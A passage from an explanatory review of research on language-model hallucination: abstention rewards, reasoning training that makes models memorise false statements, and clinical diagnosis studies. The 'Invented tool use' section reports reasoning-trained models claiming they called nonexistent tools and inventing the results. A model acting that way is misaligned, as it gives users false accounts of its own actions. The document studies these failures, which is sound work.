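Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. These models are far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, and larger models in three of the families responded more to the threshold. But the result shows that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is taking the stakes into account, because it may just be reacting to the mention of abstaining.

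To apply the threshold from outside the model, Moon used questions with known answers to convert the models' self-assessments into probabilities. A conversion based on one set of trivia questions worked badly on another set, where at a threshold of 75% the system scored worse than if it had always abstained. A hospital or law firm that tuned such a system on exam questions could have the same problem with real cases.

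### Training models to abstain

If instructions are not enough, developers can change the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, using a separate model for each penalty. The following results are for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The share of right answers at a penalty of 10 is calculated from the other two figures.

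| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and removed only about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 removed about 9 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 26 right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The researchers saw the same kind of trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set not used in training. Too large a penalty can make a model stop answering altogether, as happened on logic puzzles when a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question.

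*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Using a separate model for each level of risk is inconvenient, but a single model that follows the user's stated threshold has been harder to train. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the prompt that Kalai and colleagues had suggested, with a random threshold and a matching penalty for each question, but the model did not follow the threshold.

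*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training method, which DeepSeek also used for R1. The method divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty. A group of 4 right attempts and 12 wrong ones therefore gets the same scores as in the 17 × 24 example, whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the scores only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

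He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Without the division, the largest penalties would dominate training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

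Another approach is to train a model to state a calibrated confidence with each answer and let a simple outside rule decide whether to show the answer. He and colleagues compared their method with one such method, RLCR, which scored better overall with the smaller model but worse with a model of 30 billion parameters. The RLCR models also stated their confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so thresholds of 91% and 99%, for example, would have the same effect.

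Learned caution can be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%, which it had not seen in training. The model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%.

Obscure facts remain the hardest case. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA questions, both models that He and colleagues trained averaged below zero across the stated targets, so they would have scored better by always abstaining. They lost about half as many points as models trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. When required to answer every question, the two models got only about 5% and 8% right, so they should have abstained on nearly all of the questions at most thresholds.

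## Experiments on factual error during reasoning training

Researchers have compared models before and after reasoning training to find out whether it causes factual errors. The results conflict, partly because the studies measured different things and partly because developers train their models differently. Training experiments published in November 2026 give clearer evidence, indicating that rewarding only the final answer can teach a model false statements it made while reaching a correct answer.

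### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Several groups have compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, R1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found R1 more accurate on two tests of factual knowledge. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found it less truthful on three other tests. Vectara, in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, reported that R1 made more unsupported claims than V3 when summarizing short articles. Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's documents, and it makes a detector for unsupported claims.

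| Test | Measure | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Answers judged truthful | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | Answers judged truthful | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA | Picks the correct one of two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| Summaries, Vectara's detector | Summaries with unsupported claims | 3.9% | 14.3% |
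| Summaries, language models as judges | Summaries with unsupported claims | 2.0–3.0% | 3.1–4.4% |

These results can all be correct. On SimpleQA, R1 answered about five more questions per 100 correctly than V3. Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the other roughly 71 per 100 R1 got wrong and how many it declined to answer. R1 may therefore have given both more right answers and more wrong ones than V3, as o3 did compared with o1 on PersonQA.

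TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. A model can recall more obscure facts than its predecessor and still repeat more misconceptions.

The HaluEval scores are harder to interpret. The model has to pick the correct answer from two, so guessing would score 50%. R1 scored barely above that, and one small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output scored 11.6%. Guessing wouldn't produce a score that low, so the small model either strongly favored the false option or often failed to give an answer that the test could read. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. They attributed most of R1's errors to a faulty reasoning step, and the next largest group to a final answer that didn't match the sound reasoning before it.

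Li and Ng conclude that training for reasoning dramatically increases hallucination. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than its non-reasoning model GPT-4o on all three of their tests. On TruthfulQA, for example, o1 scored 62.4% and GPT-4o scored 59.0%.

Vectara's test measures faithfulness to a source, so a summary can score lower even when every statement in it is true. For example, R1's summary of one article called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show, which is true, but the article only named the show's two hosts. In another summary, R1 wrote "COVID-19" where the article had only "the disease".

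For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people checked 50 pairs of summaries on which the detector had given R1 and V3 different verdicts. They found unsupported claims in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They classed 33 of R1's cases and 7 of V3's as benign, meaning that general knowledge or common sense supported the addition, which left 13 cases for R1 and 12 for V3. The pairs were not a random sample, but most of R1's extra hallucinations seem to have been true additions.

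Adding a fact from memory helps a model on SimpleQA but counts against it when it summarizes a text. Such additions are more dangerous when the model works from a patient's notes, because a plausible one may be false for that patient.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. R1's rate was nearly four times V3's according to Vectara's detector, but about one and a half times according to pairs of language models acting as judges. The detector seems to be better at spotting true additions, though Vectara has a commercial interest in that result. The detector agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries in the sample, while a language model with a simple instruction agreed on 14%.

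R1's written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the additions. When Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had produced for each article, V3's rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without it. The company suspects that something else in R1's training is the cause but could not identify it.

### Results by training recipe

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped the reasoning models by how developers had trained them. The full training process, used for R1, is fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some developers skip the fine-tuning, and others only fine-tune, usually on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation).

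| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
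| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with the full recipe, including R1, improved on both tests, by at most five percentage points. Every model trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about two thirds of its accuracy. All five distilled models had a lower average across the two tests.

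Yao and colleagues looked for faults in the reasoning that might explain the losses. In what they call flaw repetition, the model goes round in circles. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations of the same invented quotation until it ran out of space, and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model decided that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The founder was Jelly Roll Morton, although Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer.)

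DeepMath-Zero showed flaw repetition in 14.7% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA and a mismatch in 4.3%. It got about 66 of every 100 questions wrong, so the two faults affected at most 13 of them. Its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, so at least a third of the loss must have another cause. When the model loops endlessly, the user never receives a false claim, so the loop is not a hallucination. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates the increase in hallucination.

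DeepMath-Zero probably hadn't simply forgotten the facts. On average, its parameters had moved less than 1/250 as far from their starting values as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which became more accurate. Small changes can still do damage, but the amount of change doesn't predict the loss of accuracy.

Training also affected calibration. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer should be right about 90% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, a distilled model. A larger gap makes getting the same answer twice weaker evidence that the answer is right.

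Yao and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it will answer correctly. They report that the probes did worse on models trained without one of the stages, and conclude that these models had lost information about their own uncertainty. However, nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies. This suggests a mistake in the table, so the conclusion needs confirming.

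The comparison by recipe has the same weakness as the comparison of o3 with o1. Yao and colleagues couldn't afford to train models, so they used released ones. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of this research, points out that these models differ in training data, rewards and optimization. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one finished model, which measures the effect of reasoning on an answer rather than the effect of training. They didn't include R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without fine-tuning and which would have made a good comparison with R1.

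### Reasoning can help a model recall facts

Some newer models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning while keeping the model's stored knowledge the same. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall* with two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning made all three more accurate on simple factual questions, even though these questions have no steps to work through.

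Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning and about 28% with its normal reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%.

Recalling related facts also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered directly, but the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers supplied facts from its earlier reasoning, excluding any statement that revealed the answer.

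Reasoning can help a model recall a birthday it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, and at most 20% of those they had apparently not stored. The gains were largest for rare facts. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

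By default, models don't recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on trivia questions can teach them to recall more. This helps explain how R1 could become more accurate after training focused mainly on mathematics and code. It had learned to write at length before answering, which also helps with recall.

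However, the facts a model recalls while reasoning may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in 100 chains of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains without a false fact led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. Because they observed false facts rather than inserting them, they can't rule out that something else, such as the model's uncertainty in that attempt, caused both. Selecting only chains whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

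### Why an outcome reward might increase errors

Li and Ng give three mathematical reasons why rewarding only the final answer could increase hallucination. They assume a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right.

Their first theorem concerns noise. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a wrong attempt leaves the model unchanged and a right attempt moves it by some amount g. The average movement is pg and its variance is p(1 − p)g². This variance is actually small when p is small. What becomes large is the variance relative to the square of the average:

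p(1 − p)g² / (pg)² = (1 − p)/p

The ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time, 9 when it is right 10% of the time, and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. Training on questions the model almost never gets right is therefore very erratic. But noise alone doesn't push a model towards false statements rather than true ones, so it explains slow learning better than it explains hallucination.

Li and Ng also argue that a model must keep producing varied answers to find the right ones, and that this variety increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof assumes that every untried answer keeps some minimum probability, which actual training doesn't guarantee. Hu and colleagues report that a model's answers easily lose their variety under basic reinforcement learning.

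The third theorem concerns confident errors. If a model always gives the same wrong birthday, every attempt earns zero, so training has no correct attempt to make more likely. The same is true of DeepSeek's method, because when all 16 attempts get the same reward, none is above or below the average and the model doesn't change. This part of the argument is sound, and it explains how a confident error can survive a great deal of training, but not where new errors come from.

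### How correct answers can reward false statements

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, identify a way that training can add errors. Their example is a question whose answer is Mount Everest. The model's reasoning includes the false statements that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both and reaches the right answer. Because an outcome reward reinforces the whole attempt, training also makes the statement about Arizona more likely.

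In mathematics, trying an idea and rejecting it is often useful because the model learns a method it can apply to other problems. Atmakuru and Goyal suspected that with factual questions the model would also learn the rejected claims. They tested this on six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a collection of articles and short books. They first taught the models the QuALITY texts through further pretraining. They then trained each model on 3,609 questions from each set with the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek and kept 1,000 questions for testing.

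They then looked for false statements in the reasoning of attempts that had reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, extracted the statements and compared them with the original story or with web sources. It also turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the statement as one option and plausible alternatives as the others. For the Everest example, the question would be "Where is Mount Everest?", with Arizona as the option taken from the false statement.

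The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved during training. Recall is the share of questions on which the model picks its own earlier false statement. The memorization score is:

average recall in later copies − recall in the last copy before the statement was rewarded

If a model picked 40 of 100 false statements beforehand and an average of 45 afterwards, its score would be 5 points. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal calculated the same score for false statements the models made on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

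| Memorization score | QuALITY, rewarded | QuALITY, unrewarded | TriviaQA, rewarded | TriviaQA, unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

On average, recall rose by 4.83 points for rewarded false statements and by 0.17 points for the others. The effect appeared in every model and on both sets of questions. An increase of about five points is modest, but the models had many false statements to learn from, since 27% to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained one, depending on the model and the questions.

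Retracting a statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. Training makes the model more likely to repeat a false fact even when the reasoning goes on to correct it.

The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because the method gives a correct attempt a higher score when fewer attempts are right. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct one scores about +1.73, as in the 17 × 24 example. If only one is right, it scores about +3.87, so training reinforces any false statement in it much more strongly.

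Training also made the models less likely to reject their own errors. When the researchers replaced one of the answer choices with "None of the above", models chose that option less often after the false statement had been rewarded, by an average of 7.23 percentage points. Neither a second round of training nor a common safeguard that penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point removed the memorized statements. The safeguard lowered the average score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

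Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a false statement from a list is different from generating it without one, so they also measured how likely the model was to generate the false statement in response to the original question. That probability rose sharply after the update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for unrewarded statements. This is better evidence of what might happen in use, but it doesn't show how often users would see these errors.

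The comparison group also has a weakness, since the unrewarded statements came from different questions. The results therefore don't fully separate the effect of rewarding a statement from other effects of training on its question. Over two rounds, training raised accuracy on the test questions by an average of about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the memorized errors.

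### Rewarding true statements in the reasoning

If rewarding the whole attempt is the problem, developers could also check the statements within it. Li and Ng proposed a way to do this in 2025. For each training question, their method uses Vectara's detector to compare every sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The attempt's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

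Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer in four sentences, and the passages support two, contradict one and don't cover the other. The reward is 1 + (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25. If this is above the group's average, ordinary training would make all four sentences more likely. Li and Ng's method reverses the sign for the contradicted sentence, so it becomes less likely. It also reverses the sign for supported sentences in below-average attempts. A model that gets every attempt wrong can still learn something, because some attempts contain more true statements than others.

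Li and Ng trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

These gains come from the whole training run, so they are not all due to the sentence rewards. Li and Ng also trained a model on the same questions with a reward for the final answer only, which gives a more informative comparison. Their method did better than this model on both MATH-500 and HaluEval throughout training. It also did better than adding the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any signs. Using more than 2,000 factual questions brought no further benefit.

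In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also checked reasoning against Wikipedia, but their reward scores the facts in the reasoning only when the final answer is wrong. The model then earns up to one extra point for true statements and loses nothing for false ones. This doesn't address the problem that Atmakuru and Goyal found, which arises when the final answer is right.

Ren and colleagues had mixed results. On SimpleQA, counting only the questions the model attempted, one distilled model improved from 1.9% to 4.6%, but fine-tuning on examples without reinforcement learning had already brought it to 4.1%. A second model fell from 5.2% to 4.6%, although it improved on a Chinese version of the test.

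Checking every sentence also takes a lot of work when the reasoning is long, and it requires a reliable source for each training question. Atmakuru and Goyal also ask how to treat a false idea that the model considers and rejects. Penalizing the idea might stop the model from learning it, but might also discourage the exploration that makes reasoning useful. A developer could perhaps apply the penalty only to factual questions, where exploration seems to matter less.

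### Invented tool use

Reasoning training can also lead a model to claim it used a tool it doesn't have. For example, a user asks for the current time in a village, and the model makes up both a clock function and the time it supposedly returned. This kind of error is especially misleading because the answer appears to come from outside the model.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a specific tool, covering 296 tools. They gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was for the model to say that it couldn't help. In the table below, the models trained to use tools started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

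| Model | Invented or misused a tool, none available | Invented or misused a tool, one irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to use tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason before using tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Training on school mathematics problems without tools also raised both rates. The model's general ability to follow instructions fell only slightly, so a wider decline in ability does not explain the increase.

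The large difference between the last two rows suggests that learning to reason caused most of the increase. However, the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning the task better. Yin and colleagues call the relationship causal in the abstract of the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In another version, they write only that the increase is "most closely associated" with the reasoning step.

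Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a smaller effect. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but the larger Qwen3-32B's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%. Yao and colleagues had found that reasoning made Qwen3-32B more accurate on factual questions. Reasoning can therefore help a model recall a fact and also make it slightly more likely to invent a tool.

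Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely reduced how often it invented tool use when it had no tools, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%, and reduced the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invented tool use unavoidably makes a model less useful, but two remedies tried on one model are too few to establish that, especially since Li and Ng reduced other kinds of hallucination while improving mathematical ability.

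### Evidence about larger models

Researchers who trained models themselves used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, because training larger ones costs too much for most universities. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers don't publish complete training recipes. These developers may already check statements in the reasoning or reward the model for declining to answer, so the size of these effects in their models is unknown.

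The conditions for memorizing false statements also exist in industry. Atmakuru and Goyal cite DeepSeek-V3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as models trained with outcome rewards on knowledge questions. The memorization score did not fall with model size, although a larger model may make fewer false statements in its reasoning and so have fewer to memorize. On TriviaQA, 42% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning sentences contained a false statement, compared with 27% of Qwen3-14B's. Their memorization scores were 3.19 and 3.56, respectively.

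## AI answers to clinical questions

Many outside researchers have tested the leading commercial models' answers to medical questions. Some of these models now diagnose difficult cases more accurately than doctors do. But models of the same generation also explain laboratory tests that don't exist and cite papers that don't support their claims.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The strongest result in favor of AI comes from a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references got 36% right, and physicians without them got 22%. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians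 scored 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's first paper on the system, describes how each case unfolds in stages, as it would in a hospital. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with access to the whole case file reveals a finding only on request. If the file doesn't cover a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

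MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes existing language models work as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. Most of its ability comes from the underlying models. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scored 78.6% on its own, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it scored about the same (79.9%) at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel added 11 percentage points on average. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* study, also attributes much of the later improvement to stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (2026) did best.

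This is the same o3 that hallucinated so often on OpenAI's questions about people.

The system's advantage over doctors depends heavily on what the doctors are allowed to use. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) of Microsoft wrote that the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) put the figure at more than twice, which matches the comparison with physicians who had references. Even those physicians were generalists working alone. As IT之家 points out, specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and the study didn't include them.

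Models may also have read some of the journal's cases during pretraining, along with the published diagnoses. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the system did almost as well on the emergency cases, which come from a database of hospital records. But all the cases were simulations, so the study couldn't show whether patients would be better off.

### An older reasoning model and emergency patients

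In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. According to M3 Global Research, they used classic training cases and the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they graded the model's diagnoses of the real patients at three points between triage (the first assessment on arrival) and admission to the hospital.

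Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. With 76 patients, the difference is about nine people, so chance could account for some of it. Still, the result is in the same direction as Microsoft's, and the model was already a year and a half old when the study appeared. The model also did better than GPT-4, which had no comparable reasoning training, although the two models differ in other ways too.

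M3 Global Research reports that about 80% of responses across the clinical reasoning tasks included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent. A response could therefore count as a success even if it also listed several diseases the patient didn't have. This is a sensible way to grade a list of possible diagnoses, since doctors use such lists to decide what to test for, but it doesn't measure how much of the response was true.

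### Step-by-step reasoning and medical hallucination

Kim and colleagues measured hallucination itself, testing 11 models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. They also compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers under chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is told to reason step by step before answering.

Reasoning significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of these comparisons, after a statistical correction for running many tests at once. That percentage doesn't measure how much errors fell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) is a better guide to the size of the effect. Its score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its errors fell from about 12 per 100 answers to fewer than 3.

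This is strong evidence that reasoning helps with medical questions. It is consistent with the experiments in which reasoning training taught models false statements, because a prompt changes how a model answers without changing what it has learned. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to models checking their own work, but their comparisons don't establish that. Gekhman and colleagues found two other ways reasoning can help: extra computation and recall of related facts.

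Models specially trained on medical texts did worse than general-purpose ones. The median rate of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for the four medical models. Scores for MedGemma, Google's medical model from 2025, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and sophisticated reasoning rather than narrow training. They may be right, but several of the medical models are small and based on older versions of Meta's Llama, so their size and age could explain much of the gap.

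One of the tests, Med-HALT, has a scoring rule that appears to penalize guessing. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25. But the published formula treats every response that doesn't match the correct answer as wrong. If *a* is the share of right answers, the score is:

*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = 1.25*a* − 0.25

A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly therefore scores 0.75, no matter how many of the rest it declined to answer. The score is accuracy on a different scale, so it can't be used to tell a cautious model from one that guesses.

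Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Some respondents presumably skipped questions, since neither percentage is possible with exactly 70 answers. The survey shows that clinicians encounter these errors, but it does not show how often.

### Errors about time and cause

Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about time or cause rather than to missing knowledge. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes an error of this kind. In the test case, a patient with a dry cough takes an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug well known for causing dry coughs. The models name the drug as the cause, even though the order of events in the question rules it out.

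The models applied a true fact about ACE inhibitors to a patient it didn't fit. To find the mistake, a reader would have to compare the dates in the patient's history. Looking up the drug would only confirm that it can cause a cough.

The 64–72% is a share of the errors that remain after step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't mean that reasoning makes errors about time or cause more common. Suppose a model makes 12 errors per 100 answers, and 4 of them concern time or cause. If reasoning removes 2 of those 4 and 7 of the other 8, the number of errors about time or cause falls from 4 to 2, while their share of all errors rises from a third to two thirds.

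The share also depends on the questions. In another part of the study, seven annotators with medical training reviewed models' answers about 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a hallucination rate of 24.6% when putting the events in order, 22.0% when suggesting diagnoses and 18.7% when interpreting laboratory results. Putting events in order gives a model many chances to get the timing wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had rates of at most 0.5% on all three tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't a reasoning model, so reasoning training isn't the only way to reach a low rate.

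With 20 cases, a single bad answer would be 5% of a model's answers on a task, so a rate of 0.25% must refer to something smaller than a whole answer. Reading it as "one answer in 400 contains an error" would probably be too optimistic.

The annotators also found omissions. The model's interpretation of one cancer patient's laboratory results didn't mention a very high level of lactate in the blood, a sign that tissues may not be getting enough oxygen. In a case of opioid addiction, the timeline left out the patient's history of using oxycodone and cocaine.

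### False details in the question

In all the tests so far, the information given to the model was supposed to be true, but real questions can contain mistakes, such as a misspelled drug or a test result from the wrong patient. To study how models respond to false information, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease.

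Suppose a case mentions a raised level of "serum quorvatin", a substance that doesn't exist. A good answer would describe the test as unfamiliar or leave it out of the reasoning. If the model explained what the raised level meant or recommended treatment for it, the researchers counted that as a hallucination.

Researchers gave six models clinical cases that each contained an invented detail, with and without a prompt telling the model to use only clinically validated information and admit uncertainty. Without the prompt, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, made no significant difference.

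Omar and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5, in a follow-up that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026.

| Model | Accepted the false detail, no warning | Accepted the false detail, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models in the 2025 study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 65% | 8% |

Without the warning, GPT-5 accepted the false detail more often than GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 is much better at solving hard problems. It accepted far fewer when warned, so it could evidently recognize most of the invented details but didn't check for them unless told to. This resembles the finding that models may have usable information about their own uncertainty without acting on it.

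A hospital can easily add such a warning to every question, and these results are a good reason to do so. But every case in the test contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have had a perfect score. The test can't show how often the warning would lead a model to dismiss a real but rare disease or an unusual laboratory test. Moon's experiments, in which small models abstained on most questions when the prompt offered that option, suggest that researchers should check this by including cases whose details are all real.

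The rates also don't measure how often GPT-5 gives a false answer in ordinary use. If one real question in 100 contained a made-up detail, a rate of 65% would produce fewer than one error of this type per 100 questions. The same rate would matter much more to a clinic where patients often misremember the names of their drugs.

### Support from medical evidence

Another way to check an answer is to see which parts of it have evidence behind them. A 2026 study (PubMed record 42748453) did this for assessments written by OpenAI's GPT-5, its smaller reasoning model o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-3.5 (2022). Evidence supported 60–65% of the content. Unsupported statements aren't necessarily false, but readers have no good reason to rely on them. The range is narrow for models released up to three years apart, a period in which models improved greatly at mathematics.

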